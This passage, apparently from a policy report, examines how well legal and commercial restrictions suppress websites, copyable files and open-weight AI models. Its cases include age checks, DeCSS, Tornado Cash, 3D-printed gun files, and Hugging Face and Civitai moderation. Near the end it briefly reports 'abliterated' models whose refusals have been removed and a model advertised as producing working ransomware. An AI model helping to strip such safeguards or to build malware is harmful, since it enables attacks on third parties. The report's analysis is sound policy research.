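If all 25 sites had restricted access, and VPN use had been as common on the noncompliant sites as on Pornhub and the others that complied, total use would have fallen further. If the people who moved to XVideos and other noncompliant sites had stopped watching instead, 59 percent of the original use would have remained. If they had all bought VPNs, 80 percent would have remained. Either way, the reduction would have been at least twice as large as the one Brown and colleagues measured. These estimates are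 optimistic in one respect, because some people would have moved to smaller sites. Brown and colleagues saw no such movement, but XVideos and XNXX were still unrestricted at the time. Florida and other states have since sued them.

Governments could also make it harder to avoid age checks with a VPN. In 1999 Lessig proposed a law requiring browsers to signal to websites when the user was a child, and noted that two companies made about 90 percent of browsers. Brown and colleagues discuss a modern version in which a phone verifies its owner's age once and sends the result to every adult site. A VPN would not disguise the user's age, but people could still go to sites that ignored the signal.

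The panel misses private browsing, and 87 percent of its devices are desktop computers, although Pornhub reports that about 92 percent of its American visits come from phones. The effects were steady over the eight weeks, but habits may take longer to change. More importantly, the panel contains no children, whom the laws were meant to protect. Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence about how children respond. Adults under 25 used VPNs more than older adults and cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers would evade the laws too. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in other homes.

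Britain introduced similar checks in July 2025 under its Online Safety Act. Similarweb estimated that British visits to Pornhub fell by 47 percent in about two weeks, while VPN apps topped Apple's British download charts. Such estimates cannot easily separate people who stopped visiting from people using a VPN to appear to be abroad. A site's loss can also be much larger than the fall in overall viewing. In the American panel, Pornhub's loss was nearly seven times as large.

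### How much people want the blocked thing

A VPN costs a few dollars a month and takes minutes to install, yet many people who could use one never do. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang tested how much of this is due to the barrier itself. They gave some university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, left others behind the usual filters, and followed both groups for 18 months. The study included 1,400 students and ran between 2015 and 2017, according to a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

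Chen and Yang found that free uncensored access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporary encouragement to do so had a lasting effect, so their lack of interest was not permanent. Lantern, which makes censorship-evasion software, reports that encouraged students spent 3.4 more minutes per week on leading foreign news sites than students given only access. At the end of the study, 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid $4.50 a month to keep their access. Reading the news made them considerably more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of its government. But they passed on little of what they had learned, and Chen and Yang calculated that the censorship system might survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access.

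If demand for information is weak, a government needs only a low barrier to keep most people from it. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long overlooked demand, believing censorship was "just a story about the supply of information". The political scientist Margaret Roberts made a similar argument in *Censored* (2018), which describes much Chinese censorship as friction, such as slow-loading pages, missing search results and foreign sites that require a VPN. People with enough time, money or interest get past these small obstacles, but most do not bother, and many never learn what they missed.

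Friction works much less well when people suddenly lose something they already value. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts found that many users responded by getting VPNs, which they also used to reach Twitter and Facebook, sites China had blocked years earlier. The block gave mostly unpolitical users a reason to get around censorship.

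Businesses that already use an open-weight model are more like Instagram's users than like the Beijing students, because they know what the model does for them and what replacing it would cost. A restriction would therefore meet less resistance if it came before many people depended on the model.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which began in December 2025, ran into very strong demand. Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to keep children out face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but there are no penalties for the children. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that the country's online safety regulator surveyed more than 4,000 families and found that the share of teenagers using social media had fallen only from 86 to 81 percent after three months. A separate *BMJ* study, described in Boing Boing's *Australia's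 social media ban not working, study finds*, surveyed 408 adolescents in New South Wales and found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used platforms covered by the law, mostly through their own accounts. The Next Web reported that the platforms had failed to check ages. In the formula, the problem was a low *a*, since most teenagers never met a barrier they had to evade.

Demand for social media is also unusual because a teenager who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, argue that an easily evaded ban may work only if compliance passes a tipping point, after which leaving becomes attractive. Teenagers in their survey said they would comply if about two thirds of their peers did, according to ECONtribute (2026). Only about a quarter of those aged 14 and 15 were complying that spring, so peer pressure favoured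 staying. The Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports that compliance had dropped to 6 percent six months after the ban began.

### Suppliers that are hard to replace

The best evidence for chokepoints comes from spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues collected about three months of junk email advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They followed the links to the shops and made more than a hundred purchases to see which banks received the money. A few banks processed the payments for 95 percent of the products advertised in these emails.

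The sellers used many web addresses and servers, and could replace any they lost cheaply and almost at once. But few banks would accept such customers, and opening a new merchant account took time and money. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that the banks were the weakest point in the business. A 2012 follow-up study by Damon McCoy and several of the same researchers found that banks closed sellers' accounts when brand owners complained to the card networks, and that repeated complaints seriously disrupted some of the businesses. The complaints had to continue because sellers looked for new banks.

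Illegal drug markets on the darknet, the part of the internet reached through anonymity software, were much harder to suppress. The FBI closed Silk Road, the best-known of them, in October 2013, and a successor with the same name opened about a month later. Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin (2015) tracked 16 such markets for more than two years and found that the trade as a whole recovered quickly from closures. A large international police operation shut several markets in November 2014, and David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that activity returned within a couple of months.

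Each closure left most of the market's buyers and sellers free to trade elsewhere. Rival markets were already open, and customers paid in bitcoin, so no bank could refuse the payments. In the formula, *a* was high for the market the police closed, but *d* was close to one.

Companies had only a little more success against Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment campaigns. In September 2022 Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, stopped serving the forum after public pressure, and several other companies followed. The forum moved between providers and domain names, and some members gathered on the messaging service Telegram. *No Easy Way Out*, a study of the episode by Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson, found that the site suffered outages for several weeks and then came back, and that its users returned quickly once the campaigners had lost interest. It also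 found that posts, active users and traffic had fallen by about half. The campaign did not close the forum, but it still did some good if the drop in activity meant that fewer people were harassed.

Kiwi Farms survived because a website needs only one willing host and there are thousands to try, whereas spammers had only a few willing banks to choose from. The effect of a rule on open-weight models will similarly depend on whether its targets are many, like the hosts, or few, like the banks. It will also depend on whether enforcement persists, since the Swedish copyright law and the campaign against Kiwi Farms both had their largest effects while people expected enforcement to continue.

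### What lawful users lose

The formula counts everyone who gives up as a success, including people the law was never meant to stop. In the American study of pornography sites, everyone on the panel was an adult with a legal right to the material, so the 10 hours in every 100 that disappeared were all lawful viewing. It is still unknown whether children watched less. Pornhub could have checked ages, as it does in Louisiana, but in most places the states had made closing the easier choice.

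Websites that cannot tell which visitors may see certain material have the same reason to be overcautious that Hamdani identified for access providers. Lessig and Resnick pointed out that a milder rule, which punishes only senders who ignored clear signs of illegality, achieves little because it gives senders no reason to look for those signs. Better information about users reduces both problems but also reduces users' privacy somewhat. A map linking internet addresses to places, for instance, would reveal a person's location to every site, whatever that person was reading.

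Blocking can also affect people who have no connection with the disputed material. Italy's Piracy Shield system lets rights holders list addresses that internet providers must block within 30 minutes, mainly to stop illegal broadcasts of live football. On 19 October 2024 the system blocked an address that Google Drive uses for downloads, and people across Italy lost access to their own files for several hours.

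Spain's football league obtained a court order under which internet providers have blocked Cloudflare IP addresses during matches since February 2025. Many Cloudflare customers share the same addresses, so these blocks have also taken shops, software tools and other unrelated sites offline for visitors in Spain. People who want to watch a pirated match can use a VPN, but a small shop can't make its customers use one.

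## Attempts to suppress copyable code and files

Unlike a blocked website, which someone must keep running, a program or data file remains usable by anyone with a copy, even after its author has gone bankrupt or been imprisoned. Governments and copyright owners have tried to suppress such files since the early 1990s and have almost never eliminated the copies. They have had much more success against companies that built a business on a file and against developers whose names they knew.

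### A program that unlocked DVDs

The film industry scrambled DVDs with a system called CSS and gave the keys only to manufacturers who agreed to build players that prevented copying. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, posted DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled a film and saved it as an ordinary file. He had developed it with two people he knew only online.

A 1998 American law forbids distributing tools for getting around copy protection. In January 2000 the studios used it to sue Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine, *2600*, had posted DeCSS on its website. When Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to take the program down, Corley linked to copies on other sites, and Kaplan later banned the links too. The defence argued that an order was futile because so many copies were already circulating. Kaplan thought that accepting this argument would reward people for spreading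 a program quickly, and he expected his order to deter others. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It accepted that computer code can be speech but held that Congress could still restrict what this program did.

The copies survived easily. Opponents printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a haiku, and one of them found a prime number that encoded it. In a separate California lawsuit, the body that licensed CSS claimed that DeCSS revealed a trade secret, but in 2004 a state appeals court concluded that too many people already had the information for it to count as secret. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice.

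The 1998 law worked better against businesses. 321 Studios sold a program for copying DVDs until a federal judge ordered it to stop in February 2004, and it closed that August. RealNetworks, a much larger company, released a similar program in 2008, lost in court the next year and gave up the product. Free programs still copy DVDs, but people have to hear about them and often install the part that unlocks the discs separately.

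### From Napster to BitTorrent

Napster, released in 1999, let people download songs from one another's computers. The songs never passed through the company's servers, but those servers held the index of who had which song, and the program was useless without it. A court could therefore stop the whole system by giving orders to one company. Later file-sharing systems relied less on parts that their operators could shut down.

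| Program or site | What its operator ran | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | The program and a central index | Closed in July 2001 after a court ordered it to block copyrighted songs |
| Grokster | A program for a network with no central index of its own | Lost in the Supreme Court in June 2005, closed that November and agreed to pay $50 million |
| LimeWire | A program for an open network | Shut down under a court order in October 2010 and later paid $105 million |
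| BitTorrent | A method of sharing files, and a program that used it | No court held its inventor liable |
| The Pirate Bay | An index of files available through BitTorrent | A Swedish court convicted four men in 2009, but the site survived |

Two lower courts had sided with Grokster because it had no index and could not tell what its users were copying. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them, citing evidence that Grokster intended to promote infringement. Grokster had courted former Napster users, made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files and earned more advertising revenue as use of the program grew. Under the Court's rule, a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product in order to promote infringement, but not if it merely knows that some customers will misuse the product.

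BitTorrent shows the limit of that rule. Bram Cohen, who released it in 2001, designed it to split large files into pieces that downloaders share with one another. Software developers use it to distribute their own work, and Cohen did not build his business on piracy. Copyright owners pursued the index sites rather than Cohen. A developer who publishes a general-purpose AI model is more like Cohen than Grokster, unless the developer advertises the model for illegal uses.

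Closing companies reduced file sharing, although it took a decade. The market researcher NPD estimated that 16 percent of American internet users were downloading music from one another in late 2007 and 9 percent in late 2010, just after LimeWire closed. LimeWire had been by far the most popular program, and many of its users did not replace it. But the decline began before LimeWire closed, and by then legal downloads had become cheap and convenient.

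The record industry also took legal action against about 35,000 individual Americans between 2003 and 2008. Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006), tracked people on a file-sharing network and found that those who shared the most cut back sharply when the threats began. Plenty of music was still available, because a few people who keep sharing a song can supply everyone else.

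### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation run by Cody Wilson, posted files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. According to a court opinion appended to Defense Distributed's *Application for Extension* (2026), the gun fires a single shot, has no serial number and leaves police nothing to trace. Within days, the State Department told Wilson that posting the files might amount to exporting arms without a licence. He took them down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies were on The Pirate Bay.

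In 2018 the federal government dropped its opposition and agreed to let Wilson publish. Several states sued, and Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the agreement. He reasoned that publication could still do harm even though copies already existed, because a file that a skilled user might find through BitTorrent is much harder to get than one on a well-known website. Since 2020 federal rules have required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly online.

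New Jersey's attorney general separately threatened Defense Distributed with legal action in July 2018 if it kept publishing 3D-printed gun files for residents' use, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). The legislature then made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed sued, arguing that the files were protected speech.

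Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges rejected the argument that all code is speech and set out five factors for deciding when it is, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The ruling was narrow. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explained that the court accepted that code could qualify, but found that Defense Distributed had supplied too few facts to show that its own files did. The court refused a rehearing in April. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* reported that Defense Distributed had asked the Supreme Court to take the case and that the state's restrictions remained in force in the meantime.

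These rules have kept the best-known supplier under legal pressure for 13 years, but the technology has still improved. In 2020 an anonymous designer published designs for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can build without any part that European law controls, and police in several countries have since seized examples. Police can find a printed gun because it is a physical object, and the state can separately regulate the ammunition, but someone who runs an AI model at home leaves much less for police to find.

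### Tornado Cash

Transfers on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, are public, so anyone can follow money from one account to the next. Tornado Cash hides the link between accounts by pooling deposits from different users. A user pays a standard sum into a pool and keeps a secret number. Later the user withdraws the same sum to a new account by proving mathematically that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which. The pools are programs that run on the network's thousands of computers. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or stop the programs.

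The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury alleged that criminals, including North Korean state hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. Companies reacted at once. GitHub, a website where programmers store code, removed the project and suspended its developers' accounts. Firms that connect users to Ethereum refused to pass on their Tornado Cash transactions, and the project's main website went offline.

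The pools kept working. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that the sanctions caused an immediate and lasting fall in transactions and left a less varied group of users, though substantial sums continued to flow in. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code within weeks, and the Treasury clarified that Americans were free to publish and discuss it.

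The Treasury has the power to block foreigners' property, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the sanctions exceeded this power because programs nobody can alter are not property in this sense. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. They had a large effect while they lasted, so the case does not show that sanctions on such software are ineffective.

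Prosecutors meanwhile pursued the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm of unlicensed money transmission in August 2025 but reached no verdict on the money laundering and sanctions charges. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the sanctions charge is that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after the Treasury had sanctioned it. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* reported in August 2026 that the retrial would begin on 26 April 2027 and that Storm's request for an acquittal was still pending.

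The DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group that supports Storm, told the court that his conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. This is an overstatement, because prosecutors also relied on the website and other services that Storm's team ran around the pools. But developers cannot be sure which conduct is criminal, and a long prosecution will deter some of them whatever the verdict.

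### Files that are a crime to possess

Unlike most of these laws, those against child sexual abuse images make mere possession a crime almost everywhere, even in one's own home. Companies and police search for the images automatically by reducing each known image to a short code, or hash, and comparing new files against a list of these codes. Some kinds of hash still match after someone has resized or slightly edited the picture. A platform can then remove the image without anyone having to see it first, according to DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a British government press release. On 16 November 2026 the government laid rules before Parliament that extend the duty to use this method to pornography sites.

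Britain also searches travellers' devices for child sexual abuse images. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the police database holds millions of known files, and border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70 percent produced useful intelligence. The new law lets officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains such images.

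Even this regime has not eliminated the images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds them and has them taken down, confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025, 7 percent more than in 2024. Such counts also rise when people search harder, so they are weak evidence of how many images there would be without the law. Matching finds only files already on the list, so it misses images that an AI model has just produced.

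AI-generated abuse imagery has quickly become common. The factsheet gives an IWF count of 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, about 260 times the previous year's figure. The IWF also found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Offenders further train ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The IWF found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

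British law already covered child sexual abuse images but not the models that generate them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers any program, electronic information or service made or adapted to create such images, including a file of weights. People have a defence if they did not know what they had and had no cause to suspect it, or if they received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting company is not liable if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly on finding out.

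The offence may not be in force yet. Parliament passed the act in April 2026. The law firm DWF's guide for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), notes that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. In late August the official text still marked the sections on image-generators as prospective, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

This is the clearest example of a government deciding to criminalise possession of some model weights. It targets derivative models with a single purpose, and the factsheet says that it will not criminalise AI developers. A general image model that could produce illegal pictures stays legal unless someone has made or adapted it for that purpose. The same approach would be much harder to apply to Kimi K3, because most people who hold a copy use it for ordinary work. Police would also need a way to recognise a model after someone had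 altered it.

American courts leave less room for such offences. Steven Anderegg allegedly used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene pictures of children who do not exist. A lower court dismissed the charge of possessing them, citing a constitutional right to keep obscene material at home, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision in August 2026 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The charges of producing and distributing the pictures stand, and governments can still ban the private possession of sexual images of real children.

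### Which files survive

These examples make copies look more durable than they are, because people remember the files that thousands of others rushed to save. When a host deletes a file that only a few people had downloaded, the file may vanish, and nobody writes about it. An obscure derivative model might be lost this way, though any famous model will survive.

A file's size also affects how many people keep copies. Programmers shrank the code for unscrambling a DVD to fewer than 500 bytes, short enough to print on a T-shirt or memorise. K3's download is about three billion times as large. Fewer people will keep a copy just in case, but enough will keep one that the model can't be recalled.

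### Encryption and the end of export licences

People who think software is uncontrollable often point to encryption. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it required a licence. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries through the internet. Customs officials began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition to rebuild the program.

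The rules still worked well against companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and sent the rest of the world one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, few enough that Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one in eight days in 1995 by trying them on idle computers. Anyone abroad could get PGP, but few people used it, and most relied on the weak encryption in commercial products.

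Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the arms rules in 1995 because they stopped him from freely publishing an encryption program he had written. During the case, the government moved civilian encryption from those rules to the Commerce Department's export rules, and he challenged those as well. In May 1999, two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech, but stressed that not all software is expression (Ninth Circuit, 1999).

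The court withdrew its opinion in the Bernstein case so that a larger panel could rehear the case, although many people cite it as having established that code is speech. The government then loosened the rules, and the court sent the case back in April 2000 without deciding it, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein's challenge to the looser rules failed in 2003. His case did not settle the separate question of whether model weights count as speech.

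The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export consumer products with encryption of any strength after a single review. Anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government. Restrictions remained for a few hostile countries, but the government had given up trying to keep strong encryption from the rest of the world. Bernstein's lawsuit added to the pressure, and so did the spread of programs like PGP, because controls that applied only to American companies led customers to choose foreign competitors. Officials had also realized that online shopping and banking needed strong encryption to be safe.

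Encryption therefore differs from the other cases. Governments still want to stop people from pirating films, printing untraceable guns and laundering money, and they keep enforcing laws against these activities even though copies of the files and code survive. They dropped the limits on encryption largely because the companies that mattered obeyed them, which harmed lawful users and American business. A restriction on open-weight models could be dropped for the same reason if many companies came to depend on the models. The 200 technology firms that wrote to the Trump administration about Chinese models have already made a similar argument.

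Strong encryption also reached most people through companies, after the law had changed. WhatsApp turned it on for about a billion users in 2016, far more than ever used PGP. Governments that want to read encrypted data now go to those companies. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest protection from British customers.

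## Control through the sites that host model weights

A government that wanted to restrict an open-weight model would probably start with Hugging Face, the main hosting site. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion. Nvidia said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the site and that it held over 3 million models.

Downloads are concentrated in a tiny fraction of those models. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's records from June 2020 to August 2025, found that the 200 most downloaded models of each week accounted for half of all downloads. Over the whole period, these came to only 2,875 different models out of 1.88 million. A host could have people examine a few thousand models, though not millions. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, however, because an inference provider may download a model once and serve thousands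 of customers, while some automated software downloads the same model repeatedly without using it.

Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face's downloads by August 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). American law can reach Hugging Face, but not the developers of these models. There are also hosts in China, where the government had blocked Hugging Face by 2023, as the company confirmed that year, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. Chinese developers often publish on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a site Alibaba opened in 2022 that had about 70,000 models and 16 million users by mid-2025. An order requiring Hugging Face to remove a model would leave any copy on ModelScope online, and people outside China could still download it.

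### From upload to download

A host can first examine a model when someone uploads it. Hugging Face has a partner scan models for malicious code and shows users the result before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects the user's computer but does not test what the model can produce.

That is much harder to judge, because the same model can serve many purposes. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) distinguishes three tests a host could apply, based on what the uploader intended, misuse the host already knows about, or what the model might be used for. Intention is the easiest to check, since the host can read the title and description, but an uploader can pass that test by writing a blander description. The other two tests require the host to investigate events elsewhere or test the model itself.

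The host can also control who downloads a model. Hugging Face lets uploaders require users to log in, accept a licence and give their contact details. The developers of StarCoder, a model for writing computer code, required all three. Gorwa and Veale pointed out that nobody verified the contact details, so the requirement might be more "friction theatre" than a real obstacle.

Hosts often prefer to make a model harder to use than to delete it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from a notoriously racist 4chan board and had it post more than 30,000 messages there. He then put the model on Hugging Face, which had no content policy covering it. Its chief executive first suggested that the files could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the online demonstration and one-click installation. Staff later blocked access completely.

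Hosts can restrict a model by country using the same kind of IP address table that Yahoo used for advertising. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked GitHub to remove programs that imitated Xi Jinping's voice. Gorwa and Veale could still open many of them from European IP addresses, so GitHub had apparently not removed them worldwide. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that made Xi sing, and the removal applied to users everywhere. Its staff cited a ban on political use in the licence of one of the model's components, although satire of this kind is legal in many countries. If hosts enforced every licence this way, any developer could write rules for them to apply.

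A hosting site's strongest measures are deleting a model and closing the uploader's account. In 2019, GitHub quickly removed copies of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude pictures of women, but Gorwa and Veale found several copies still there in 2023. Closing an account only slightly slows a persistent uploader, who can open another.

### Rules and enforcement in 2026

GitHub's 2019 rules banned pornographic content but didn't make clear whether the ban covered programs that could generate it. GitHub now bans any project designed for, or that encourages, using AI to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It considers how a project is configured and marketed, so it still relies heavily on what the developer intended.

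In November 2025, Hugging Face changed its terms after warnings from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to create child sexual abuse material, including images of real children. The new terms require all account holders to take steps to prevent their models from being used to make such material or terrorist propaganda. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does not act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The requirement applies to uploaders everywhere and was still in the May 2026 policy, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

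Enforcement has been much weaker than the rules suggest. In July 2026 the campaign group AI Forensics tested the models behind Hugging Face's most prominent image-editing Spaces, which are small apps that let visitors use a model in their browser. Seven of the top nine models undressed the person in a test picture when given a simple request. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the group's report, also states that 73 percent of the requests the group monitored were sexual, and that most of these were for undressing or sexualising someone. Only 3 percent of the Spaces the group audited showed any sign of checking the pictures they produced. A letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited the finding that none of the nearly 500 Spaces in that audit checked what users typed or uploaded. The European Commission said it was examining the report,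 according to MLex.

These failures are not due to the weights being open. A Space runs on machines that Hugging Face provides, so the company can filter requests or shut it down, just as the developer of a closed model can. In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to produce such images, which suggests that Hugging Face could do the same.

Models that help with cyberattacks are harder to classify because defenders use the same capabilities. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July more than 6,500 models on the site carried tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". These tags mean that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into computers, but a model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for that.

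In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Other accounts openly advertised models for attacks, and one said its model had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only the first model. If it is judging models by their names, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing different names.

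### Two failed withdrawals

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a torrent of them on 4chan. Meta sent copyright notices to Hugging Face and GitHub, which removed some copies and a tool for downloading the files, but the torrents kept working. By mid-March a programmer had made the smaller versions run on a laptop, and a Stanford group had trained the smallest to follow instructions for less than $600.

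Meta's notices and licence still influenced people with reputations to protect. The academics who built Vicuna, a popular derivative, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users needed the original files to rebuild the model. Anonymous users posted complete versions anyway. A business that built a product on the leaked files risked a copyright claim, a risk that lasted until Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a licence that allowed most commercial use.

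Microsoft's attempt to withdraw a model failed for a different reason. In April 2024 one of its research teams published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the weights re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, and inference providers sold access to the largest version.

The researchers had released that version under the Apache licence, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute the files, so the people who reposted it were within their rights. Hugging Face had no legal reason to remove the copies and left them up, so nobody tested whether it could have kept the model off its site. But the episode shows that a developer has little time to change its mind, and that a permissive licence removes the main legal tool Meta had used.

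### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, a site for image models founded in 2022, had far more trouble with fake pornography than Hugging Face did. Many of its files are adapters, small add-ons that teach a general image model one person's face or one style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) notes that adapters take little time, computing power or skill to make. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804 were labeled as imitations of a real person.

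Civitai adopted rules against sexual images of real people in 2023, but Gorwa and Veale found that it seemed to send a model for human review only if the uploader had labelled it as depicting a real person or a child. The site also let users offer payment for a model of a named individual. The rules led to some removals, and one user responded by spending an hour downloading every celebrity model he liked.

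Payment companies achieved much more. Civitai's models were free, but the site needed cards to sell memberships and an online currency that users spent to generate images. Early in 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content under pressure from payment processors and made depictions of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card payments still stopped on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people, and gave new laws in the United States and Europe as another reason, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a competitor, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic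 and celebrity models under pressure from payment processors.

Civitai gave uploaders some notice before it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and users on the chat service Discord used the time to save copies. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, using a program that moved files there in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* explains that the uploaders gave the files names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. Users had to know of a separate website, where they could look up a model's old name or address and get a link to the new copy.

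So about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared through this effort. Use may have fallen by much less than nine tenths if the archivists saved the most popular models first, and people could have kept private copies or moved others elsewhere. But the surviving models were harder to find than before, which probably put off some people. In May 2026, an updated version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted over 29,000 search results on Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with sexual deepfakes. The terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also describe many harmless models, so the count is a poor measure of how much of the banned material remains.

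Few companies would process payments for Civitai, which made it vulnerable in the same way as the sellers of fake medicines who advertised through spam. Hugging Face earns money from many other customers, so pressure through payment companies would be harder to use against it over one kind of model.

### Tracing an altered model

Hugging Face could easily have found and removed the 5,000 re-uploaded models by comparing its files with a list of the deleted models' SHA-256 hashes. Civitai identified each file by this hash, which is always the same for identical files. Wagner and Cetinic had such a list, and a reporter used it to find copies through the archivists' website.

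Matching files by their SHA-256 hashes finds only exact copies of a model. Unlike the hashes that still match a picture after it is resized, a SHA-256 hash changes completely if someone alters a single weight. People change models for ordinary reasons. They compress them to fit on smaller machines, train them further, or merge two models by averaging their weights. A ban that covered only a model's original file would miss thousands of versions that do much the same thing.

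Hosts cannot rely on uploaders to say where a model came from. Hugging Face has a field for naming the model that an upload is based on, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60 percent of models on the site list no parent model. Making the field compulsory would be an easy first step, but dishonest uploaders could still enter false information.

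Researchers have tried two main ways of tracing a model. The first is a watermark that the developer inserts before release, such as a distinctive answer to a secret prompt. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that watermarking can require expensive retraining and make the model worse. Watermarking also depends on the developer's cooperation. The second is a fingerprint, a pattern the original model already has and its derivatives are likely to inherit.

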